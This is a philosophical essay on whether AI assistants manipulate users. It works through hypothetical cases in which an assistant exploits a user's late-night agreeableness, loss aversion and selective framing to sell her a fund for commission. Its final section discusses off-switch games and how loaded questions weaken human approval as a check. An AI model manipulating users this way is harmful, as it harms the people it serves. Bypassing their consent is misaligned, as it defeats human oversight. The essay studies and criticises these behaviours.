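That separation answers most of the objection. An assistant that gives Mara good arguments in short sentences isn't exploiting her, because she has no reason to reject her preference for short sentences. Its influence might still be hidden, since she can't guess why brevity works so well on her. But if the purpose of guessing is to let her defend herself, this doesn't matter much, because she doesn't need to defend herself against a clear explanation.

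### Mistakes, and whose standard counts

Robert Noggle, a philosopher at Central Michigan University, instead defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. He defends this view, the Mistake Account, in *Manipulation* (2025) and returns to it in a later article, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). The mistake might be holding a false belief, giving something too much weight, or giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

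Suppose the assistant asks Mara at half past ten at night and mentions only the fund's 8 good periods. If she agrees because she is in an agreeable mood, she is mistakenly treating the mood as a reason, even though the number was true. The assistant didn't create her evening weakness, but it brought that weakness into a decision she could have made at breakfast.

The choice of figures is less clear. Mara overrates losses, so hearing about the fund's successes might correct that mistake, or it might push her too far and replace it with the opposite one. To tell which, we would need to know how much weight the fund's losses deserve, and reasonable investors disagree about that.

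In this version, the knowledge asymmetry has no role of its own. An assistant that comes across the half-past-ten question by chance causes the same mistake as one that planned it, although it may be less blameworthy. In Noggle's original 1996 theory, by contrast, a manipulator moves someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator himself considers ideal for that person, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Lying similarly depends on what the liar believes to be true.

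On the 1996 theory, the assistant's knowledge can change the verdict. Suppose two assistants ask Mara the same question at the same time of night, and both think she ought to decide carefully. Only one knows that she decides badly at night, so only that one is leading her away from what it considers ideal.

Noggle considered judging manipulation by the recipient's own ideals but rejected the idea, arguing that influencers don't know enough about other people's ideals to tell whether they are manipulating anyone. A detailed user model weakens that argument. An assistant that has read Mara's messages for years might know quite well how she wants to make financial decisions, and could reasonably be held to her standard instead of its own.

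Werner gives a strong reason not to let the influencer's ideals set the standard. He imagines Egon, who values only his own desires and sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon lies, flatters and plays on emotions, but he never leads anybody away from what he considers ideal, so on this theory he never manipulates. A company could similarly train an assistant to treat owning the fund as the best outcome for every user. On this theory, the assistant could then push Mara toward the fund as hard as possible without manipulating her. Werner concludes that the theory must consider whether the influencer's ideals are valid. That seems right, and it matters even more for an assistant whose ideals, if it has any, come from the company that sells it.

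### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Klenk thinks someone manipulates another person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons she may have for it. He is a manipulator even if he knows she has excellent reasons, because he would have used the same method even if it had shown her none of them. Klenk first called this carelessness but later preferred "indifference", because manipulators often plan very carefully.

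On this account, the assistant clearly manipulated Mara, even if she had a good idea of what it was doing. It chose half past ten because she would say yes then, and it would have chosen that time whether or not it helped her understand the fund. If it had waited until morning because she takes in information better then, it would have used the same knowledge about her without manipulating her.

Klenk also argues more generally that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. If it did, an attempt would stop being manipulation as soon as the target saw through it. Suppose Mara happens to remember an article about late-night decisions just before she answers. On the hiddenness account, the assistant didn't manipulate her, although it did exactly what it would have done if she hadn't remembered. Klenk adds that the hiddenness account puts some of the responsibility on victims, who could have prevented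 the manipulation by being more alert. It also encourages governments to teach people to spot manipulation when they ought to regulate the people who do it.

Susser and colleagues partly answer this with their idea of manipulative practices, which can be manipulative even when they fail. The worry about blaming victims is also less serious when the weakness is a blind spot. Nobody could sensibly blame Mara for missing a pattern that only her assistant had recorded, and no public course on manipulation could teach her about it.

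Klenk's account may cover too much. He cites Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview, which doesn't look like manipulation. Klenk's definition seems to count it, because a candidate usually picks a suit to make a good impression and would wear it whether or not it revealed any reason to hire him. In Klenk, *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters arguments for protecting it because that will get her elected. Klenk says she manipulates the voters, although the arguments are sound and their conclusion is true.

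By the same reasoning, an assistant would be manipulating Mara if it gave her a complete and balanced explanation of the fund only because complete explanations earn good ratings. Many people would be happy with that assistant. Klenk can still call it manipulative, because he doesn't think that manipulation is always wrong. Parents who get a small child to bed without reasoning with her manipulate her, in his sense, and he suspects that this is often permissible. But then an assistant's critics have to show both that it manipulated someone and what was wrong with doing so.

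### Wrongs outside the person's reasoning

The philosopher Sophie Gibert rejects the standard view, which many of these theories share, that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, bypasses or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning and so keeps them from acting autonomously. She argues that this view picks out the wrong cases and misdescribes how manipulation relates to autonomy.

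If Gibert is right, showing that Mara reasoned well isn't enough to clear the assistant. Suppose that at half past ten at night she reads everything, asks sensible questions and gives good reasons for buying the fund. To show that the assistant wronged her, a defender of the standard view would have to find some fault in her thinking caused by the late hour. A critic who accepts Gibert's argument could instead ask what the assistant owed her and whether it was entitled to pick that hour. On Gibert's argument, the assistant also doesn't wrong Mara simply because some influence on her wasn't rational.

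In a 2022 article, *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, the legal scholar Natali Helberger and her colleagues argue that the unequal relationship between consumers and digital businesses makes everyone vulnerable, including people with no special weakness. The company collects the data, designs the setting in which people choose, and can keep adjusting it.

Under this view, Mara was vulnerable before the assistant learned anything about her evenings, because it could keep looking for a weakness in her while she couldn't do the same to it. A user with no late-night weakness would be vulnerable too. This explains why the asymmetry is troubling even before anyone uses it. But if everyone is always vulnerable, we can't use vulnerability to tell which requests exploit people. An assistant that reminds Mara to pay her electricity bill has the same power over her as one that sells her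 the fund at night, so to tell them apart we still have to ask what each did with that power.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if the hiding is intentional. If an assistant has no intentions, nothing it does is manipulation in this sense unless a person is using it to manipulate someone.

Both could be missing in automated testing. Suppose a company sends 1,000 users a question at 9 a.m. and another 1,000 the same question at 10 p.m. In the morning group 300 agree, and in the evening group 450 do. The software then automatically moves everyone's questions to 10 p.m. The company's staff wanted more people to agree, but none of them thought about tired users, and the software only compared agreement rates. Users who are easy to persuade at night will still say yes more often.

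Klenk argues that theories based on an intention to trick can't readily account for this kind of testing. His own theory can, because the people who switched on the testing didn't care how it produced its results. He also suggests that we can judge a system by the function of its methods. If a recommender system offers another video to keep someone watching, rather than to show her reasons for watching it, it functions manipulatively whether or not it intends anything.

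Other researchers have tried to define manipulation without requiring intention. Jessica Pepp and her colleagues raised the question of whether manipulation requires it in a 2022 chapter, *Manipulative Machines*. In a 2023 paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed that a system is manipulative if it behaves as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the person affected and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains, in the relevant sense. Under this definition, someone could be manipulated by technology that has no intentions.

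Susser and colleagues' account allows for unintended manipulation more than their definition suggests. They judge manipulative practices by what a reasonable person should expect, and a company that lets software search for the hour when people are least likely to refuse should expect it to find their weak moments. The company may not have intended to exploit tired users, but it can hardly call the result an accident. Intention still matters in their account, because they also say that investigators should ask whether the influencer was trying to hide its efforts.

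The case changes again if the system predicts its effect on one particular person. Suppose the assistant estimates that Mara is 70 percent likely to agree if it mentions the fund's 8 successes, and 40 percent likely if it mentions the 2 failures. Once it has made this estimate, choosing how to put the question also means choosing how likely she is to agree.

The assistant had to choose some wording, but it didn't have to choose the wording that would get a yes. Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative because every question has to be framed somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones, travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train, is bound to bump into other passengers. If he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was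 inevitable.

The assistant might foresee the effect without aiming at it. A dentist foresees that a filling will hurt, but the pain isn't why he drills. Perhaps the assistant mentioned the successes because the fund's brochure does, and the extra 30 percentage points had nothing to do with its choice. But it knew about them, and unlike the dentist, it could easily have avoided the effect by waiting until morning or telling Mara about her evenings. It therefore needs some other good reason for what it did. An offer that closes at midnight would be a good reason to ask at half past ten, especially if the assistant said so.

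Predicting an influence therefore doesn't always make it manipulation, but it does mean the influence can't be excused as an accident. Foresight also suggests a way to understand "as if" intentions. If an assistant mentions successes to users who respond to successes and failures to users who respond to failures, and this always gets more of them to agree, then the predicted effect explains the assistant's wording, whatever anyone at the company intended.

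However, a system can learn to do this without explicitly estimating the chance that Mara would agree, because training for approval could favour late questions and hopeful wording. The system would then have neither intention nor foresight in the ordinary sense. In that case, the question is what its developers should have foreseen, since they could have checked whether it treated users differently at night.

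### What the asymmetry changes

Most of these theories don't need a new definition for cases where only the assistant can see the weakness. Noggle can still ask whether the assistant caused a mistake, and Klenk can still ask whether it cared about showing Mara her reasons. In both cases, knowing her better gives the assistant more ways to do what already counted as manipulation. The exception is Noggle's 1996 theory, in which the speaker's knowledge of the listener can make a sentence manipulative.

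For Susser and colleagues, the assistant would have to disclose more when only it can see the weakness. Making its aim clear may be enough if it relies on a weakness that Mara shares with most people and could guess at, but if she can't see the weakness, she needs to know about that too. This is the most defensible revision of the vulnerability-exploitation account, because it follows from what they already say about smokers. Without a limit, though, the assistant would have to tell Mara about her taste for short sentences whenever it wrote to suit that taste. One possible limit is to require disclosure only for dispositions she wouldn't want to decide by.

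The asymmetry can also make the wrong more serious, as Susser and colleagues' view of targeting implies. Noggle holds that the worst manipulation not only causes a mistake but also damages well-being and autonomy. An assistant that could return to Mara's weakness every night might damage both. Cohen (2025) argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. On his view, we would have to look for harm in what the assistant did with its knowledge rather than assume it.

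Helberger's emphasis on the unequal relationship is most useful for deciding who has to prove what. To complain about the half-past-ten question, Mara would have to know that she is agreeable at night, that the assistant knew this, and that it chose the time for that reason. She knows none of this, but the company may be able to find it all in its records. The company may have a good explanation for the timing, but Mara can't be expected to disprove one she has never heard. It is therefore fair to expect the company to explain itself, much as the law of undue influence can require an explanation from someone who profits from another person's trust.

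## Can an accurate framing that suits the person still be exploitation?

The company might defend its assistant's questioning of Mara at half past ten by saying that everything the assistant told her was true and that it chose its words to suit her. Both claims may be correct, and they are a good defence against a charge of lying but a weaker one against a charge of exploitation, because true words can suit a person in more than one way.

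### Two ways to suit a person

A message can suit a person because it is about something she has reason to care about, or because she is unlikely to resist it. A surgeon about to operate on a pianist's hand should tell her early about a small risk of numb fingertips, even if he would mention it last to most patients. Another surgeon notices that a patient never questions him in front of her husband, so he brings her the consent form when her husband is visiting. Both surgeons have tailored their approach to the patient, but the second has done so to make her less likely to question him.

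Experiments on personalised persuasion mostly measure whether people changed their minds, so the results don't show which of these approaches was used. A tailored message that raises agreement by 5 points may have given people a reason they cared about or relied on a weakness. Sometimes one sentence does both. Hearing that the fund's fees are low gives Mara a reason she cares about, but it might also stop her asking about anything else.

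The company's claim to accuracy is also ambiguous, because an assistant can be accurate about the fund, about Mara, or both. The assistant she asked about her mother's investments told her only true things about the fund, but it wrongly decided that she was too afraid of losses. Accuracy about Mara isn't a defence either, since an assistant needs to know that she is more agreeable late at night both to protect her and to take advantage of her.

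True statements can also leave a listener with a false belief. Suppose two shops both charge 100 euros in cash and 103 by card, but one advertises a surcharge for cards and the other a discount for cash. Cohen (2018) uses a similar example in *Manipulation and Deception* and expects most people to conclude, wrongly, that the second shop is cheaper, even though neither shopkeeper has said anything untrue.

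### The case that true words can't exploit

Rational persuasion means giving people true and relevant information. If the assistant tells Mara something true and relevant to whether she should buy the fund, and she buys it for that reason, it seems to have persuaded her in the ordinary, respectable way. Anyone who objects has to explain what the assistant should have done instead, since it had to frame the information somehow, and a framing that wasn't tailored to her might have served her worse.

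Good teachers fit their words to their students. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who thought that a teacher must sometimes give beginners "a general though somewhat inaccurate notion" of a difficult theorem so that they can learn something easier first. Cohen doesn't regard this as manipulation, because the inaccuracy helps the student understand the subject as a whole. If a teacher may simplify a theorem until it is slightly wrong, an assistant that only chooses between accurate sentences may seem to be doing little wrong.

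The assistant also can't avoid the problem by telling Mara everything. Cohen's 2018 article points out that someone can mislead people with the whole truth by giving them more detail than they can follow, for example when a doctor asks for consent to treatment. A 90-page prospectus might leave Mara knowing less about the fund than two well-chosen sentences would.

Cohen also argues that we owe people less help with their reasoning than this debate tends to assume. He thinks everyone has a duty not to tell others falsehoods. Making sure they draw sound conclusions from the truth would be a form of help, and he considers duties to help either weaker or not duties at all. He says the shopkeeper with the cash discount manipulates his customers but doesn't deceive them, and that much everyday manipulation, such as waiting for a good moment to ask a favour, is innocent.

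This defence works better for shopkeepers than for assistants. Cohen allows that a duty to help can become as strict as a duty not to harm, depending on what people owe each other in a given context. Customers don't expect a shopkeeper to help them reason well about his prices, but Mara uses an assistant partly to help her think about her money, so it can hardly reply that her conclusions are her own business.

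### True articles and open martinis

Susser and colleagues hold that people can use the truth to control someone's decision, for instance by reminding her of an unimportant fact so that she gives it too much weight, or by mentioning that her friends believe something in the hope that she will too.

Their two drinking stories also show why suiting the person isn't a defence. The friends who secretly posted articles about alcohol may have posted only accurate ones, and they appealed to a worry you really had. The friends with the martinis appealed to a desire you found hard to resist. Susser and colleagues call only the friends with the articles manipulators, even though their appeal suited you better.

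A person can therefore hide an appeal to something you rightly care about, or openly tempt you with something you can't resist. Suppose the first group had sent you the same articles with a note saying they thought of you because you were going out that evening. They would have used the same facts and worry, but you would have known who was trying to influence you and could have told them to mind their own business. On Susser and colleagues' account, the note would have made this persuasion rather than manipulation.

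Susser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to public information. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because shoppers understand why the labels are there and the labels help them deliberate. They are less sure about a campaign in which Minnesota told residents that 90 percent of them pay their taxes, hoping to persuade the other 10 percent. The figure was true, but they consider the campaign "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state conveyed the information, because its purpose may have been hidden. That seems too suspicious if the figure came in a letter from the tax office, since most people could guess why it was included. The campaign would be a better example if the figure had appeared in what looked like an ordinary news story.

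### What a choice of words gives away

So far the argument has assumed that responding differently to equivalent frames is a mistake. According to *Framing Effects*, an overview of the research, psychologists commonly take results like the disease problem as evidence that human decision-making is incoherent. If the assumption is wrong, an assistant that chooses a frame may not be exploiting any weakness.

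In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that logically equivalent frames can give a listener different information. If someone describes minced beef as 75 percent lean, you might reasonably guess that most beef is fattier, because people tend to mention what stands out. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, describes an explanation of this kind, in which each frame conveys a different reference point. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to her choice from which one the speaker chose. They argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only if the frames are information equivalent.

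The rival explanation is that "lean" simply brings pleasant thoughts to mind. Leong (2017) contrasts the two views and notes that the rival one treats the effect as an irrational bias.

There is recent evidence that listeners draw inferences of this kind. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 Americans read a short report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and half read the reverse. Everyone then had to choose which gender was naturally more skilled.

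The researchers also asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who didn't mention the sentences comparing girls and boys, 77 percent chose boys after the first wording and 35 percent after the second. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51 and 29 percent. People who did better on a separate test of working out what a speaker's word order implied were more likely to choose the group that the wording had set as the standard.

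Holmes and colleagues conclude that many framing effects are a natural product of communication. The link with the separate test is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain by carelessness alone. However, the participants' skill led them to pick up an implication that the report's findings did not support.

Mara could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that of 100 financial advisers, 50 like a fund and 50 don't. Of those who like it, 40 mention its 8 successes and 10 mention its 2 failures. Of those who don't, 20 mention the successes and 30 the failures. If Mara hears about the successes, she can be 67 percent confident that her adviser likes the fund, because 40 of the 60 advisers who mention them do. If she hears about the failures, she should be only 25 percent confident (10 out of 40). She can therefore reasonably treat the wording as a recommendation.

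Now suppose that all 100 advisers earn a commission and know that Mara is more likely to buy if she hears about the successes. They will all mention the successes, though only 50 like the fund. Her confidence should be 50 percent, but it will be 67 percent if she assumes that advisers still choose their words in the usual way. Her reasoning is fine, but the advisers have made one of her usually reliable assumptions false, which is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence.

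Sher and McKenzie's argument supports Mara's side more than her assistant's. If responding to a frame is a sensible way to learn what the speaker thinks, an assistant that picks frames for their effect sends her a false signal. It may even be deceiving her. Cohen counts a literally true statement as a falsehood if competent listeners would normally take it to imply something false. He classes the cash discount as manipulation because he thinks customers misjudge what the shopkeeper told them. But if Mara correctly takes "8 successes" as the kind of thing an adviser says when he likes a fund, the fault is in the message rather than in her judgment.

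If the assistant told Mara how it chooses its wording, she could stop treating that wording as a recommendation. In Holmes and colleagues' study, participants who noticed the influential sentences were less influenced by them, but only when the sentences played on a stereotype the participants might want to reject.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez also argues that some framing effects are rational. This could happen when two descriptions remind a person of different things she values. Mara might think of the 20,000 euros as her pension or as the money she would use if her mother fell ill, and it could be sensible to take more risk with a pension. Both descriptions are accurate. But an assistant that mentions only the pension to get her to agree has steered her response by choosing which of her values she will think about, even if that response is reasonable.

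### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons and sound arguments. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities.

The standard view can handle some of Gorin's cases. In one, Ms Jackson, who is 90 and very ill, insists on an expensive treatment for one of her lesser ailments. Her doctor thinks it would be futile and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to upset her. He tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it. Everything he told her was true, but the way he presented a number led her to give up on what she wanted most, which was to improve her health and live longer.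 Gorin accepts that the doctor subverted her reasoning.

In two of Gorin's other cases, nobody's reasoning goes wrong. In the first, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, so he never tells the lie. Gorin says that if you later read about the plan in the man's journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, even though everything he had told you justified your trust.

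In the second example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which most voters don't want to hear about. She finds out which other policies are popular and argues for them well. Gorin stipulates that these policies are also the right ones, so people who vote for her because of them are responding to good reasons. He still thinks she manipulates them, because a manipulator cares whether a reason will work on someone, and sometimes a good reason works best.

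If Gorin is right, the company can't defend its assistant just by showing that Mara decided well on true information. But his examples show less about exploitation. The candidate doesn't use a weakness in the voters, since responding to a good argument isn't a weakness. She is insincere about why she is arguing, which may well be manipulative without being exploitative on the vulnerability-exploitation account.

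Gorin's later definition of manipulation covers influence by means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing effects, defaults and background music. Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either, and nobody calls that manipulative. His objection suggests that an influence needs some further feature to count against the influencer. Five versions of Mara's case, all with an assistant that tells her only true things, help show what that feature might be.

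### A frame chosen because it tips her

In the first version, the assistant earns a commission on the fund. It mentions the 8 successes rather than the 2 failures because it expects this to make Mara 30 percentage points more likely to agree.

The count is accurate. The assistant relies on Mara's sensitivity to losses, by choosing wording that doesn't trigger it, and on her assumption that the wording reflects what it thinks. In its defence, she can subtract 8 from 10 herself, and an honest friend who liked the fund might have used the same words.

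But the extra 30 percentage points have nothing to do with the fund. Even if Mara stands by her caution about losses, she would hardly defend letting 20,000 euros depend on which of two equivalent numbers she heard. This version is exploitation because the assistant knew her answer could depend on the choice of number and took advantage of that, much as Ms Jackson's doctor did. The honest friend might have said the same thing, but that doesn't excuse the assistant, because he wasn't choosing his words to exploit her weakness.

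### A worry she really has

Now suppose Mara is afraid that her mother will soon need care and that she will have to pay for it at short notice. The assistant tells her she could withdraw money from the fund within a week, but might have to sell at a loss in a bad year.

This is true and directly relevant to her decision. The assistant relies on her concern for her mother, and she would want that concern to affect where she keeps the money. An adviser who knew about her mother and didn't mention this would let her down.

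The best argument against the assistant comes from Gorin. Perhaps the assistant earns more if Mara buys a different product, and it searched through everything true about the fund for the fact most likely to put her off. If so, it used her worry to influence her choice. But she still had good reason to want the information. The commission makes the assistant less trustworthy, and the assistant ought to disclose it, but telling her the fact doesn't exploit her.

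This defence is limited because a real worry can seem larger than it is when someone mentions it at the right moment. If there is only a 5 percent chance that Mara's mother will need the money in the next five years, an assistant that talks about nothing else will mislead Mara about how much that risk matters.

### The right words at the wrong hour

In the third version, the assistant tells Mara about all ten periods, including how much the fund gained or lost in each. It asks for her decision at half past ten because she agrees to things then.

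Nobody could fault what the AI said. It could point out, as Cohen does, that people pick a good moment to make a request all the time. A child who waits until his father is in a good mood to ask for a bicycle isn't doing anything terrible.

In a harder case from Cohen's book, a beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father already has his hand in his pocket, the chocolates make the beggar's need look more urgent, and the father's children are watching. Giving is in keeping with the father's values, and he gives, but Cohen says the beggar still manipulated him.

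The beggar's timing helped the father see a reason to give, because the contrast between luxury chocolates and a man in need is relevant to that decision, but it also made refusal embarrassing, which is not such a reason. Using the late hour to get Mara to buy the fund is also exploitation, because the hour gives her no reason to buy and only makes her less likely to examine the reasons she already has. Complete information can't make up for that, because the weakness affects how she uses the information.

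### True facts with one missing

In the fourth version, the assistant tells Mara at a sensible hour that the fund beat a savings account in 8 of the last 10 periods, charges low fees and is easy to leave. It doesn't tell her how large the differences were. In each of those 8 periods, 20,000 euros in the fund ended up 500 euros ahead of the same sum in savings, but in each of the other 2 it ended up 4,000 euros behind.

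Compared with savings, the fund gained 8 × 500 = 4,000 euros and lost 2 × 4,000 = 8,000 euros over the ten periods. On average it did 400 euros worse per period, although it beat savings in eight of the ten. Telling Mara about the 2 failures as well wouldn't have corrected the impression, because both equivalent frames leave out the size of the gains and losses.

Every summary leaves something out, as the assistant could point out, and omitting the name of the fund's manager would be fine. But anyone who hears that a fund usually wins will assume that its losses aren't big enough to cancel out its gains, unless the speaker says otherwise. Mara relied on her assistant to mention what mattered, which is a healthy habit and one she could avoid only by giving up on advice altogether.

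Most people would call this deception. Susser and colleagues would also call it manipulation, because they regard deception as a way of exploiting someone's lack of perfect information. That seems right, but the assistant barely needed a user model, since it could have misled almost anybody with the same three facts.

The order of the facts can matter as much as their selection. Cohen describes a speaker who wants a listener to be furious with a colleague over a mistake. The speaker reports everything truthfully but names the real culprit only a few sentences later, when the listener is too angry to calm down completely. An assistant could similarly wait to tell Mara about the 4,000 euros until just after she had agreed, and its full transcript would still contain every relevant fact.

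### Correcting a bias without asking

In the last and hardest version, the fund is better. It finishes 1,000 euros ahead of savings in each of the 8 good periods and 2,500 behind in each of the 2 bad ones, so on average it beats savings by (8 × 1,000 − 2 × 2,500) / 10 = 300 euros. But Mara gives every euro of loss twice the weight of a euro of gain, so to her the average feels like (8 × 1,000 − 2 × 5,000) / 10 = −200 euros. The assistant has no stake in her answer. It expects her to turn down an investment that it thinks would suit her, so it stresses the 8 successes to cancel out her bias.

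This assistant may use the same words as the one seeking a commission, and those words may appeal to the same disposition, but it is trying to get her to see the fund as it is. If the fund had been bad, this assistant would have tried to get her to turn it down, while the other would have kept talking about successes.

Gorin discusses a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that agrees with her own considered judgement. He thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing wrong, because her depression keeps her from responding properly to reasons and she has good reason, by her own standards, to make the decision. Noggle asks whether an influence improves or degrades someone's position as a decision-maker, so he could say that correcting a bias isn't manipulation.

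Cohen disagrees. In one of his examples, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and intends to follow it himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He gives her the advice in a flat voice so that she won't guess that he plans to follow it. Cohen considers this manipulative, although Michael's advice is sincere and he is only preventing her from rejecting it for a bad reason.

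The main objection to the assistant's correction is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it steers Mara for her own good without asking her. Gorin's defence of the doctor doesn't easily apply to Mara, who isn't depressed and can respond to reasons if someone gives them to her. It is also unclear whether her own judgement favours the fund. If she really minds losing a euro twice as much as she enjoys gaining one, −200 is the right answer for her, and the assistant has talked her out of it.

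Even if the assistant is right about the bias, people often care more about making a decision themselves than about getting the best result. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment although a decorator might do it better. Mara may also want to decide for herself what to do with her savings.

The assistant could tell her that she seems to give losses a lot of weight, show her all ten results, and ask whether she wants to decide that way. This would give her most of the help that the slanted frame does, and let her answer that she is cautious and likes it that way. The assistant nearly always has this option, but the depressed patient's doctor may not, because explaining a depression to someone doesn't lift it.

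The objection also disappears if Mara has asked for the correction. She might tell the assistant that she panics about losses and would like it to remind her of the gains. If it later stressed the gains, it would be carrying out her wishes, even if she had forgotten the request.

Without such a request, the correction still isn't exploitation in the usual sense, because the assistant is working against her weakness and gains nothing from it. But Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation if she didn't know what the assistant was doing, for the same reason they condemn the friends with the articles. It is a much smaller wrong than selling her a fund for a commission, but an assistant that could have been open with her has little excuse.

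### What decides the verdict

If everything the assistant says is true, the most important question is whether Mara would want the disposition it relies on to affect this choice. She would want her worry about her mother to affect it, but not her late-night agreeableness or her tendency to respond differently to equivalent wordings. The answer doesn't depend on how much the assistant knows about her or whether the message suits her.

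An assistant also takes advantage of her if it chooses a frame because it will tip her decision. If it uses such a frame without choosing it for that reason, it has been unlucky or careless. The reason for the choice distinguishes the assistant seeking a commission from the one that wanted to correct her bias, even though both may say exactly the same thing.

An ulterior motive alone shouldn't settle whether an accurate framing is exploitative, but it matters more when the person who has the motive raises the subject. Cohen imagines that David hopes to meet Dina's friend at a party, and truthfully tells Dina that she would make useful contacts there. If Dina had asked him whether she should go, Cohen thinks his answer wouldn't be manipulative. If David suggested it himself, knowing that she was interested in him, Cohen thinks he manipulated her. By the same reasoning, a company may earn a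 commission from a true and relevant answer to a question Mara asked, provided that the answer doesn't leave out something she needs. The company has more to justify when its assistant raises the subject.

Openness matters less than Susser and colleagues suggest. It can turn a secret correction into honest advice, because Mara is then free to reject it, but it doesn't always remove the weakness. If the assistant tells her at half past ten that she agrees to too much at night, and then asks for her answer anyway, she may well accept the point and still buy the fund.

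## What is a person's answer worth when the AI can predict it from the wording?

The assistant asks Mara about the fund to find out what she wants. If the wording of a loaded question produced her answer, the assistant has learned very little about what she wants, whether or not the question exploited her.

### Why an assistant asks at all

An assistant that knew exactly what Mara wanted could do it. In assistance games, which are models of an AI helping a person, the AI starts out unsure what the person wants and has to learn it. One principle of this approach, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

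In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when such a machine should ask first. The machine can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. If she always allows good plans and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be good or bad, because the machine learns which from her answer.

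This argument holds only if her answers follow her interests. If they have nothing to do with whether the plan is good, waiting for them amounts to choosing at random between acting and not acting, and the machine might as well pick whichever looks better. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child a big red off switch.

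### What a loaded question does to a yes

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Mara would endorse moving her savings if she thought it over properly. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) When the assistant asks an ordinary question, she says yes 80 percent of the time if she would endorse the move and 20 percent of the time if she wouldn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance that she would endorse it, once she has said yes:

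(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.80

Now suppose the assistant picks its wording to win her assent. She says yes 98 percent of the time if she would endorse the move and 90 percent of the time if she wouldn't:

(0.98 × 0.50) / (0.98 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.52

The first yes raised the chance from 50 to 80 percent, but the second raised it from 50 to only about 52 percent. Mara may have been equally sincere both times.

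The loaded wording also makes her answer nearly useless as a check on the assistant. Out of 100 such questions, 50 concern moves that she would reject on reflection. She stops 40 of these when asked the ordinary question, but only 5 when asked the loaded one. Suppose a good move gains her 100 euros and a bad one loses her 100. With the ordinary question, she approves 40 good moves and 10 bad ones, for an average gain of 30 euros per question. With the loaded one, she approves 49 good and 45 bad, for an average gain of 4 euros. If the assistant moved the money every time without asking, her average gain would be zero.

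A no to the loaded question is still slightly stronger evidence than a no to the ordinary one, because she had to resist the wording to say it. It lowers the chance that she would endorse the move to 17 percent, compared with 20 percent after a no to the ordinary question. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) relies on a similar idea when it treats people who choose against a frame as revealing what they prefer. But the loaded question produces only 6 noes in 100 answers, compared with 50 for the ordinary one.

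Mara's answer is still meaningful if the assistant can predict it because it knows what she wants. If she always wants her electricity bill paid, she will say yes however the assistant asks. Her answer means less when the assistant can predict that she will say yes to one wording and no to another. The assistant may even know that there is only a 52 percent chance her yes reflects what she wants, but anyone who reads the record a year later will see an ordinary yes.

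The same arithmetic can favor not asking when an assistant knows its user very well. If it is already 90 percent sure that Mara would endorse the move, going ahead without asking gains her 80 euros on average, while asking the ordinary question gains her only 70, because she will turn down more good moves than bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, generally, a machine has less reason to ask the surer it is and the more mistakes the person makes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) similarly finds that an AI that knows everything the human knows has no incentive to defer to them.

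I take this as a reason to treat Mara's answer as more than evidence. It is her money, and her yes gives the assistant permission, which no prediction can replace. She might also know something the assistant doesn't, such as what her mother's doctor said this afternoon. But if she would have said yes to almost any proposal, her yes is poor permission as well as poor evidence.

### No wording is neutral

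The obvious remedy is a neutral question, but even professionals struggle to write one. In 2015 the British government planned to ask voters, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. Wired-Gov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015) reports that the Commission tested this question and recommended adding "or leave the European Union", with answers that named the two options. BBC News' *EU referendum* reported that ministers said they would adopt the new wording, though it still had to put one option first. LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* quotes earlier advice in which the Commission said it had tried to make the country's existing membership clear while keeping the yes and no answers, but some perceived bias remained in every version it tested.

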